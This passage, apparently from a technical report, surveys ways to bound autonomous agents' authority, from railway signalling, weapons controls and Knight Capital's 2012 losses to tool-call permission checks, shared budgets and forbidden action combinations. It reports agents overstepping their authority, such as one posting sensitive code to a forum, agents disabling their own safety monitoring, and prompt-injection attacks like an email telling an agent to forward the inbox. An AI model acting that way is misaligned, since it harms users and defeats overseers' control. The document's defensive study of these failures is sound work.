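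The same limits apply in automatic driving mode. Software controls the throttle and brakes, and ETCS still fully protects against excess speed and overrunning. The driving software can change without anyone rewriting the movement authority.

### Limits for weapons and military agents

A railway can specify exactly where a train may go because it controls the track. The user of an autonomous weapon knows much less in advance and doesn't choose the specific target, time or place of an attack, because the environment triggers the weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes three kinds of control to compensate.

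Controls on a weapon's use restrict its types of target, task, area, duration and effects, and include ways to deactivate it and make it fail safely. Controls on the environment keep civilians out of the area or confine the weapon to places without them. Controls on human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

For example, a ship's air defence system might be allowed to fire only at incoming missiles, within 5 kilometres of the ship, for 30 minutes, and with at most 20 interceptors (the figures are invented). The navy would first close the surrounding airspace to civilian aircraft, and an operator would watch the system and be able to stop it at any moment. The short duration and small area leave less opportunity for the situation the commander assessed to change before the authority expires.

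Unlike the other measures, closing the airspace restricts other people instead of the weapon. The limit is safe only while the closure holds. If an airliner strays into the area, the weapon is still authorised to do everything it could do before, even though the facts that justified this have changed.

Boulanin and colleagues list what should be limited but don't set specific values for the limits. They recommend that states work out how the measures apply in practice, and that any new rules address human obligations instead of technological fixes. They also note that ethical concerns may call for further constraints on weapons used against people.

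*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes permissions, set by type of employment, for AI agents that advise commanders in the Brazilian armed forces.

| Employment | Information available to the agent | What the agent may do | What stays with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, financial and maintenance data | Query data, write reports and analyses | Any action that directly affects operational systems |
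| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level plans | Produce analyses and scenarios | All decisions, by general officers and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Command data for a theatre of operations | Correlate data, propose courses of action | Approval, by the operational commander |
| Tactical | Sensor data from a platform or unit, potentially in real time | Give immediate alerts and suggestions | Direct control of any effect on weapons |

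A human must approve every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. The same software could therefore have different permissions in a supply office and on a warship, which fits Gillespie's practice of tying limits to a position in the hierarchy.

The scheme is conceptual, and Braga and colleagues have yet to test a prototype. It also leaves out the hardest part of writing a limit, because in all four rows the agent only produces information. The levels differ mainly in what the agent may read and whom it advises. An agent with authority to reroute a supply convoy by itself would need limits on distance, cargo, time and risk, which the four labels don't provide.

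### The delegation envelope

*Toward a Science of Intent*, from April 2026, puts such conditions into a general formula. The delegation envelope D is the set of actions that an agent may take on its own:

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

A is the set of available actions, and the symbol ∧ means "and". An action a belongs to the envelope only if all four conditions hold:

- σ: it is what the user actually asked for.
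- ε: it rests on admissible evidence.
- π: it follows a permitted method.
- ι: the institution has given the agent authority for it.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The new flight must arrive before the meeting starts (σ). The agent must use the current travel policy and seat data less than 15 minutes old (ε). It must check the policy before it holds a fare, and it must be able to release the hold (π). It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare difference is at most 200 (ι).

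A domestic flight in the same cabin would satisfy the last condition if it cost 140 more, but not if it cost 260 more. Even at 140 more, the flight falls outside the envelope if the seat data are 40 minutes old, though an ordinary spending limit would allow it.

Often the agent cannot be sure that a condition holds. It may have inferred the meeting time from an ambiguous email, for instance. The second version of the formula therefore uses a probability:

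Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) ] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action and α is the required probability, which may rise with severity but never fall.

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 98%, 97%, 99% and 99% to the four conditions (these figures and the thresholds are invented). If the conditions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.93

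Suppose the specifier requires a joint probability of at least 90% for holding a fare, which the agent can undo, and 99% for buying a non-refundable ticket. The joint probability must lie between 93% and 97% whether or not the conditions are independent, so the agent may hold the fare but must refer the purchase. (The paper's own example is stricter and forbids the agent to buy a ticket without approval.)

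A high threshold is harder to meet when several conditions must all hold. If four independent conditions each have a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 96%. To reach 99% overall, each would need about 99.75%. Where to set the thresholds depends on the harm done by mistakes and the burden of referrals.

The formula is reliable only if the probabilities put into it are accurate. If an overconfident agent assigned 99.8% to each condition in the example, the total would be 99.2% and the purchase would pass. The paper acknowledges that these estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed, and presents no experiments. Railway engineers can measure how a brake performs over many stops, but nobody has a comparable test record for whether an agent has understood a particular email.

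An agent may also interpret two wordings of the same rule differently. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes measuring this with a score called envelope stability. Suppose a specifier rephrases "same cabin" as "same class of travel". If the agent treats ten actions as permitted under at least one version, but only seven under both, the stability for that change is 0.7. The full score is the average over many such changes. A specifier could run this test before deployment and rewrite any phrases that give unstable results.

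### The problem of "reasonable"

Gillespie describes the authority check as, in effect, a test of whether an action's consequences are reasonable. At the bottom of the hierarchy, a specifier can replace "reasonable" with physical limits such as a maximum speed, force or temperature. This is much harder higher up, because "reasonable" is a "societal and legal term, not an engineering one" (*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*). Gillespie expects engineers, lawyers and social scientists to need several rounds of work to turn it into fixed limits.

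Even physical limits can take a long time to agree on. Earlier ETCS specifications left the braking calculation to suppliers, whose equipment then gave different stopping distances for the same type of train. National systems had also relied on very different safety margins, some of which were hard to identify. According to ERA, the industry needed more than ten years of discussion to reach a stable specification. But everyone involved agreed on what a stopping distance was, and tests on a track could show whose calculations were wrong.

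A care robot has no equivalent of a test track. The person writing its rule wants it to call for help when a reasonable carer would, but writes "after three refusals" because a machine can count refusals. That number will often be wrong. A reasonable carer might call after a confused patient refuses insulin once, and might never call about a vitamin pill. Adding conditions for the drug, the missed dose and the patient's state of mind brings the rule closer to what a carer would do. But the rule's writer has to choose a few facts in advance, whereas a court can consider every fact of the case after the event.

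One option is to set the number cautiously, so that almost everything inside the limit is plainly reasonable, and refer the rest. The insulin patient would then get a call after the first refusal, and so would the person who doesn't feel like taking a vitamin.

In ETCS, a driver in staff responsible mode may change the maximum speed and distance. The handbook makes the driver responsible for entering "reasonable values", but the railway has not defined "reasonable" here and leaves the driver to judge it. The equipment checks whether the figures fall within an expected range. If they don't, the driver can overrule the check by holding a button for two seconds.

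The law on weapons relies on the same word. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users need enough control to have "reasonable certainty" about an attack's effects. A limit of 5 kilometres and 30 minutes may help a commander reach that certainty, but it cannot guarantee it for every coastline and every day of a war.

### Who may change a limit during operation

Under Gillespie's rule, a superior may temporarily change a node's limit if the superior's predictions allow it. The specifier must still decide many details, including what the superior must predict, how confident it must be and when the change expires.

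The railway's override procedure is far more complete. It specifies who may grant the exception, the form of the instruction, a maximum speed, several events that end the exception automatically, and who is responsible until then. The automatic ending is especially worth copying, because a temporary permission that somebody has to remember to cancel can easily become permanent.

Tightening a limit is easier to check than widening it. *Toward a Science of Intent* shows that if every new condition is at least as strict as the old one, and the available actions stay the same, the new envelope lies within the old one. Lowering the fare cap from 200 to 150, for example, cannot permit anything that was previously forbidden. Giving the agent another tool, or splitting one action into several, is a revision, and somebody has to examine the envelope again. A tighter limit can still do harm, for example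 by stopping a train in a smoke-filled tunnel, which is one reason the driver is allowed to reverse after a trip.

A superior also needs control over the node's world model, since a new model changes the predictions that the authority check tests. Gillespie therefore lets only the next level up authorise changes to a model.

A train driver in staff responsible mode can change the speed and distance limits, which is an exception to the rule that a node cannot widen its own range. The train must be stationary, and on lines without trackside signals the signaller must first have authorised the movement, but no second person has to approve the driver's figures. The 4D/RCS layout lets designers replace a human with a machine. Before replacing the driver, they would need to remove this permission, or the machine could set its own limit.

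## What stops a node from exceeding its limit?

A node may receive its limit as an instruction, or something outside the node may block any action that exceeds the limit. An AI agent often has only the instruction. European trains have both, because a display shows the driver the permitted speed and separate equipment brakes the train if the driver ignores it.

### Limits the node is only told about

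In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents keep to limits given only in words. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their users' instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and to consult a forum. The agent has no authority to post from the user's account, but nothing technical prevents it. In one run, it published sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix. A test that checked only whether the agent finished the job would have counted this run as a success.

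The test covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness, and 26.6% for the worst. Overall, it was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so filtering out attacks would still leave many violations.

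Agents did better in other tests. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), they carried out none of 300 denied actions and completed 293 of 300 approved ones. Results were in between in *DeputyBench* (2026), a test of agents in company software, where four models took prohibited actions in 17% to 37% of runs with suspicious circumstances, although they completed over 90% of the matching legitimate tasks.

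The clarity of the limit probably explains much of the difference. An agent can easily obey a refusal that names the action, but Zhang and colleagues' agents were asked for help with an error and had to infer from that request that they shouldn't post on a forum. *DeputyBench* supports this explanation. When agents could look up the relevant permissions, they did unauthorised harm in 3.8% of runs. On 27 tasks where the testers hid that information, agents took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs.

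In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent that misreads its instructions this way will also judge itself to be within its authority, because it relies on the same misreading when it checks. Repeating the instruction more firmly may not help. The limit needs to exist outside the agent, in a form that the agent's interpretation cannot change.

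### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a design for such a limit since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked a panel of experts how to do this safely. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but did little against a legitimate user who wrote a program to take control of the operating system, which contained the access controls.

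*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do, regardless of the purpose of the attempt. The list works like a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. An entry might allow a user to read a file but not write to it.

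Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **It must check every action.** If some programs run without checks, they become part of the security mechanism themselves, and engineers have to examine them just as strictly.
- **Nobody must be able to tamper with it.** A program that can alter the check can give itself any permission.
- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases and that every action passes through it.

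Anderson used the requirements to explain why a Honeywell computer of the time was insecure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, which ran without that confinement, so the hardware did not check every action. Treating the operating system as part of the mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Several teams had also broken into it, which showed that it could not protect itself.

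Such break-in exercises are a poor substitute for a small mechanism. Anderson pointed out that they can reveal flaws but can't prove there are none, since a better team might have succeeded where one failed. No known team had failed by then. Likewise, an AI agent that stays within its limits throughout a test hasn't been shown to be unable to exceed them.

For simple numerical limits, the code for Gillespie's authority check is small enough to test completely. However, the emergency actions in 4D/RCS bypass the check, so by Anderson's reasoning, the code that selects them is part of the safety mechanism and needs equally strict testing.

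Tampering is a more serious concern because the check is inside the node, in the behaviour generator. If the node's learning software runs on the same computer as the check and can write to the memory that holds the limit, it can change the limit. The check is independent of the node's judgement only if the designers put it where the rest of the node cannot reach it, for example on a separate processor.

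Even a perfect reference monitor would enforce a list that grants the wrong permissions. Anderson's design also assumes that the system has correctly identified each user, that guards and locks protect the building, and that the hardware works.

### Four questions about an enforcement point

A separate box with its own processor may look independent but not be. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) offer a method for checking this in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*. All three work for a security company, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, and they apply the method to the company's own protocol as well as to general examples.

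The main example is a device that signs documents with a secret key. A client prepares the requests, the device's operator controls whether the device accepts and signs them, and an administrator can install maintenance software. Four questions test whether the device limits what the client, operator and administrator can do. For each question, a different change to the design makes the device fail.

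| Question | How the signing device can fail |
|---|---|
| Who can change its rule? | The client can send an update that rewrites the rule for accepting requests |
| Who can supply the inputs it accepts? | Nobody can change the rule, but it relies only on credentials and approvals that the client controls |
| Who can switch it off? | The client can force the device to stop refusing requests, though they still pass through it |
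| Who can go around it? | The administrator can install software that signs by another route |

Wu and colleagues then work out who can produce a signature. For each possible route w to the action, they list the independently controlled parties that the route needs, Req(w). A group of parties X can cause the action if it contains everyone needed for at least one route:

Req(w) ⊆ X for some feasible route w

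Here the ordinary route needs the client and the operator, and the maintenance route needs only the administrator:

Req(ordinary) = {client, operator}

Req(maintenance) = {administrator}

The client cannot sign anything alone, so the device does limit the client. It doesn't limit the administrator, who can sign without asking anybody.

The calculation counts parties under separate control, not components. Suppose an AI agent makes a payment through four components. If one party controls all four, including their updates and password recovery, that party can make the payment alone. If a second party controls the final component and its updates, the payment needs both parties. A rule that two out of three managers must approve a payment gives little protection if one help desk can reset all three passwords.

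The question about inputs matters most for a node that observes the physical world. Suppose engineers moved the army vehicle's fording limit to a separate, tamper-proof processor that still took the stream's depth from the vehicle's world model. The vehicle could not change the rule, but it would supply the only number the processor checks. A depth gauge wired directly to the processor would make the check more independent.

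Employees of a security company have an interest in recommending separate security devices. But readers can check the set calculation by hand, and the results for Havenlon's own protocol aren't especially flattering. Its ordinary route needs five independently controlled parties, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three. Wu and colleagues also leave open whether some other route avoids the final check. The method depends on a complete list of routes, since a forgotten debugging port could add a route that needs only one party. The examples are worked on paper, so they don't show how often real systems fail any of the four questions.

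### Knight Capital: limits that stopped nothing

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its software kept sending orders that no automatic limit stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

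Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router, SMARS, was a node in Gillespie's sense. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent them to exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when the child orders had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed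 the omission.

When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. From 212 parent orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These led to over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

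Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made matters worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Knight had several controls, but none of them could stop the router.

| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | They came before the router, which produced the excess orders |
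| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't apply to these orders, which Knight had received before the market opened |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | Knight hadn't connected it to any automatic stop |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they happened, displayed no limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged in heavy trading |
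| 97 automatic emails before the market opened, mentioning a Power Peg error | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

Knight's $2 million limit is the clearest example of a limit that was written down but not enforced. Its unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At a constant rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to react, even with the limit displayed. Knight knew how to build an automatic control, because one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

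The SEC also suggested a check that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For each parent order, the shares already bought plus those in outstanding child orders should never exceed the number the customer asked for. This check is simple enough to test completely, and nobody has to know in advance which fault might cause an excess. To satisfy Anderson's requirements, it would have to run outside the router's code and cover every order leaving it.

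Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

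### What the market access rule requires

A rule against this kind of failure was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), in November 2010. It applies to any broker or dealer that has direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, or gives customers such access.

The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders before they reach the market if they are erroneous or would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. Erroneous orders include duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size. The broker has to check for these errors both order by order and over short periods.

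The rule also requires the checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading. The broker may contract out some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them and cannot contract out the financial limits. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

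For customers, these provisions answer some of Wu and colleagues' questions, but they protect less against the broker's own mistakes. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that referred only to "processes" for complying with the rule and, because of an unnoticed drafting error, didn't state that the controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

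### Permission checks outside the language model

An AI agent's language model produces text, and other software turns some of that text into tool calls, such as a command to search a mailbox or send a message. Engineers can put a check between the model and its tools, as *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does. Each rule in *Progent* names a tool and the values it may receive, and fixed code compares every call with the rules. The code blocks any call that matches no rule and sends the agent an error message explaining the refusal.

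In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permission to read messages and post to Slack. One of the messages contains an instruction from an attacker to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent tries to obey, the check blocks the call because no rule permits sending email.

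A fixed set of rules would be too narrow for some tasks and too broad for others, so Progent uses a language model to write the first rules from the user's request and to propose changes as the agent learns more. Because this model could also be fooled, a separate program uses formal logic to check whether each change narrows or expands the set of permitted calls. Changes that narrow the set take effect automatically, but changes that expand it need approval. In Gillespie's terms, a request to expand the rules is a referral if it goes to a human or a higher node.

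Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two standard collections of attacks on agents.

| Test | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The Progent paper reports that the agents remained as useful as before in both tests. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. How useful an agent remains depends heavily on who approves these changes, because Progent can also automatically reject every expansion of the agent's permissions. With that setting, the agent in the example could find Alice's email but couldn't carry out the instructions in it.

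An agent that refuses everything will never exceed its authority, so a low rate of unauthorised actions means little without a measure of completed work. In a larger set of runs in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, agents left 68 of 3,300 approved actions unfinished, about 2%. One agent carried out an approved cancellation and then asked again about a second action the user had already approved. These failures came from how the agents handled permissions, and a check that only blocks calls would not correct them.

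The results for Progent measure resistance to attackers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found more overstepping under ordinary pressures. A check on tool calls should help with both, since it applies the same rules whatever the agent's reason for the call. For the forum task, a rule that let the agent read posts but not write them would have kept the code private. But a person or a model has to write that rule, and if a model writes it and takes "consult the forum" to include posting, the check will let the agent post. Progent therefore moves part of the interpretation from the agent to whoever writes the rules, and a human can at least inspect those rules before the agent acts.

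### Gaps around the check

A permission can also end between the check and the action. Suppose an agent checks at 10:00 that it may publish a document, the user withdraws permission at 10:01, and the document goes out at 10:02. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) compares several defences, running each 18 times per model. There were 12 unauthorised effects without a defence, and still 9 when the system checked again before the action. There were none when the system combined the check and the action into one indivisible step, so that the permission could not change between them.

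A check on tool calls also depends on predicting what each call will do. Reading a named file is a simple action, but a call that runs a program may change hundreds of files and contact other computers. If the rules allow the agent to run any program, the check approves the call without examining what the program does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes several systems that check actions closer to where they take effect. For example, AgentBound restricts the programs behind an agent's tools, and ceLLMate intercepts the requests that a web browser sends. These systems can catch actions that a check on tool calls would miss, but it is harder to determine what an action means at that level. A request to a web server may look much the same whether it saves a draft or publishes it.

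Keeping passwords from the agent removes another way to bypass the check. An agent that has the password to a bank account may find a way to use it without going through the approved payment tool. In a scheme called SUDP, a separate custodian holds the password, so the agent can propose any payment but can't make one itself. The user approves a precise description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it.

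## Do safe limits on each node make the whole system safe?

The limits on all the nodes together restrict the behaviour of the whole system, as Gillespie claims in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, but the restriction is weaker than it sounds.

Let A₁, A₂, … Aₙ be the sets of actions that n nodes may take without referring. If every node obeys its limit, every action in the system belongs to

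A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

Limits on each node stop it from taking actions forbidden to it. If none of a care robot's nodes may use force, the robot will not use force. This guarantee is enough when the harm comes from a single action.

Safe limits on each node don't make the whole system safe when two actions combine to cause harm. Suppose one node in a software-run house may close the air vents to save heat, and another may light a gas heater. Either action is safe alone, but together they can fill a room with carbon monoxide. Someone who can only limit each node separately has to forbid one of the two actions to every node, so the house loses either its heater or its way of saving heat.

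Railways avoid this problem by setting the trains' limits together. Two trains could each stay within their movement authority and still collide if both authorities covered the same stretch of track. The radio block centre issues both authorities, so it can keep the two trains apart.

### Three nodes, one budget

Suppose, for example, that a parent node may spend £2,000 on a job without referring the decision upward, and each of its three subordinates may spend £1,000. If each subordinate buys £1,000 of equipment, every authority check passes and the team has spent £3,000. If nobody deducts these purchases from the parent's own allowance, the parent can spend another £2,000, bringing the total to £5,000. Gillespie's claim still holds, because the limits do cap the total, but whoever gave the parent £2,000 probably expected the whole job to cost no more than that.

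*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that closes this gap for AI agents that spend a human's money. A sub-agent receives a spending limit only if its parent can reserve that amount from its remaining budget, so the third subordinate in the example never gets its limit. Everything a sub-agent spends also counts against its parent's budget.

| Request | Result | Parent's unreserved budget |
|---|---|---|
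| None yet | | £2,000 |
| £1,000 limit for the first subordinate | Reserved | £1,000 |
| £1,000 limit for the second subordinate | Reserved | £0 |
| £1,000 limit for the third subordinate | Refused | £0 |

When the third subordinate tries to pay £1,000, it has no authority to do so and must refer. The team's spending stops at £2,000.

Reserving whole limits in advance can leave money idle. If the first subordinate needs only £200, the other £800 stays reserved while the third can buy nothing. A designer could instead let all three keep a £1,000 limit and reserve money only when one of them asks to pay. The third payment would then fail, despite being within that subordinate's limit, because the first two have used up the parent's budget. This avoids idle money, but two unimportant purchases can block an important one later.

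With either method, the software has to check the budget and reserve the money in one step. Otherwise two subordinates could both find £1,000 left at the same moment and both spend it. AESP handles no other request between the check and the reservation. It also keeps the reservation after releasing a signed payment, because the agent could still send that payment later.

The shared total also has a gap, because AESP counts each currency or other asset separately and does not convert between them. An agent with limits in two currencies can therefore spend up to both limits.

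Wang has built AESP as open-source software but has not yet reported results from the planned experiments. The test set will include about 50 attacks in which every payment passes all the checks, such as a burst of small payments that uses up the daily allowance within minutes. A shared budget doesn't prevent such a burst, but it caps the loss.

### Authority that shrinks down the chain

Besides money, a superior passes on access to data and permission to act, and these should also shrink at each step down, a rule security engineers call attenuation. *Overlaying Governance* requires every delegation in a chain to be narrower than the one before, and explains why existing access tokens are poorly suited to this. Under OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act for a user in another, a token's contents can't change after the user agrees to them. If a coding agent passes part of its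 work to a ticketing agent, the system needs several nested tokens, none of which can adapt when circumstances change.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives attenuation a formula. A node's scope S lists the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions forbidden to it (X). The scope of the node at position i in the chain is

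S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here S(pᵢ₋₁) is the superior's scope, S_role(pᵢ) is the scope that the node's own role allows, and ⊓ combines the two:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A subordinate node may use only the resources, actions and data that both its superior's scope and its own role allow, and it may not use any combination that either one forbids. Suppose a superior may read, edit and email documents, and a subordinate's role allows reading and deleting. The subordinate may only read, because its role doesn't include editing or emailing, and its superior has no permission to delete that it could pass on. Software outside the agents works out the overlap, so an agent cannot widen its own scope.

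A node that uses a permission well may still be a poor judge of who else should have it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore suggests requiring a separate permission to pass permissions on.

A scope lists the kinds of action a node may take but doesn't limit how much of each it may do. Muruaga adds a delegation budget with six ceilings, which the system sets at the start of a session and never raises further down the chain. The examples here are invented.

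| Ceiling | Example |
|---|---|
| Depth of delegation | An agent may pass the task down at most three times |
| Cumulative "blast radius", a score for potential damage | The total may not exceed 1.0 |
| Irreversible effects | At most two bank transfers |
| Sensitivity of data | Nothing more sensitive than internal documents |
| Combination across domains | No joint use of personnel and sales systems |
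| Computing cost | At most £5 |

The blast radius of a resource is a score from 0 to 1 based on how many people and systems the resource affects, how hard damage would be to reverse and how sensitive the data are. Muruaga's examples include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. By default, the ceiling falls to 70% of its previous value at each step down.

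Suppose the top agent has a ceiling of 1.0. Its sub-agent gets 0.7, too little to open the customer record. The next agent down gets 0.49, enough to open a team document. But if the agents above it have already used 0.14 on a calendar entry, it has only 0.35 left and cannot open the document.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources a node can reach under this rule never grows from one step of a chain to the next. The software also gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, which used chains of two to eight steps.

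The proof covers one chain at a time, so it doesn't rule out several subordinates of the same parent together exceeding the parent's limit. Three sub-agents with ceilings of 0.7 could each open one team document and use 1.2 between them, more than their parent's 1.0, unless they draw on a common total. The three £1,000 limits also satisfied attenuation, since each was smaller than the parent's £2,000. Attenuation keeps authority from growing down a chain, but a system also needs a shared budget to limit the combined authority of siblings.

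### Forbidding combinations

Neither rule would stop the vents and the heater, because both actions can be within scope and cost almost nothing. The list of forbidden combinations, X, is meant for such cases. Muruaga's main example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they allow the agent to leak the documents.

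The system records the types of action taken during a session, including those taken higher up the chain. If its list of forbidden combinations includes reading confidential files and emailing outsiders, whichever happens first in a session blocks the other. An attacker could try to get around this, for example by reading a file, copying it into a new document and sending that document to an internal account. These steps might not include a forbidden pair, so the list can also include longer sequences.

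Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can then produce a prohibited outcome, on three conditions. Every such outcome must depend on at least one pair of actions in the list, the system must check actions one at a time, and the list must stay the same throughout the session. (A similar proof covers the longer sequences.)

The experiments used three collections of attacks on AI agents. For InjecAgent and ASB, Muruaga checked prepared attacks against the rules without running a model. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the harmful tool call directly into a working agent's run, as if an attacker had taken over its model.

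| Test | Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| ASB | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Data theft | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the direct-harm attacks that succeeded in InjecAgent did so because they needed only one action, which the agent was authorized to take. The stealthy attacks that succeeded in ASB used two data-export tools that were labelled in the test as ordinary writing. In AgentDojo, destruction and manipulation fell because of a separate check that compares each action with the user's declared task.

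Whether the list is complete matters a great deal. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the rate of successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

The protection also blocked useful work. Across 949 AgentDojo runs, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions. Some legitimate tasks need a forbidden pair of actions, such as reading a report and emailing it to a client. The user can allow the pair before the session starts, but the agent cannot add that permission later.

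These results don't establish that a system needs a separate check on combinations. Muruaga also tested Progent, Shi and colleagues' check on individual tool calls, using hand-written rules. Progent also stopped every attack in the AgentDojo settings where the two could be compared, and left agents about as useful. Careful rules for single calls may therefore be enough against familiar attacks. All the tests were artificial. Muruaga's system is also known to miss an agent that reads a file in one session and sends it in another, because its record restarts with each session.

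The list of combinations is also a list of prohibitions, so any combination missing from it is allowed. A closed list, which allows only the combinations it names, would be safer but much longer. With 20 types of action there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and somebody would have to approve each one that the nodes might need.

### Compliant agents, discriminatory results

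Some harms show up only when thousands of decisions are added together. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. All three authors work at the AI lab of the bank Santander.

In their example, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has "thin files", meaning short credit records. Lending agents are less sure about these applicants and take points off for the uncertainty:

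score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

λ measures how cautious the agent is. Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold for a loan is 0.40, and two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.60 (these three figures are invented). With an uncertainty of 0.30, the applicant with a full record scores 0.45 and gets the loan. The thin-file applicant, with an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.275 and doesn't.

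The local check tests only whether an agent treats applicants with the same score alike. Every agent passes, because these two applicants have different scores. Yet the bank approves far fewer people from the thin-file group.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such agents, which adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, without a single violation of the local check. When a monitor watched the gap and reduced some agents' authority as soon as it passed 5 points, the gap stayed at 5.2.

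This evidence comes from a simulation. Its agents are formulas instead of language models, its applicants are synthetic, and it raises the agents' caution by a small average amount at each step, so a widening gap is largely built in. The monitor also reads the true gap directly, which a real bank could not easily do. The researchers present the simulation as an illustration of a mechanism, not an estimate of what happens in real lending, and they don't claim that Santander uses the system.

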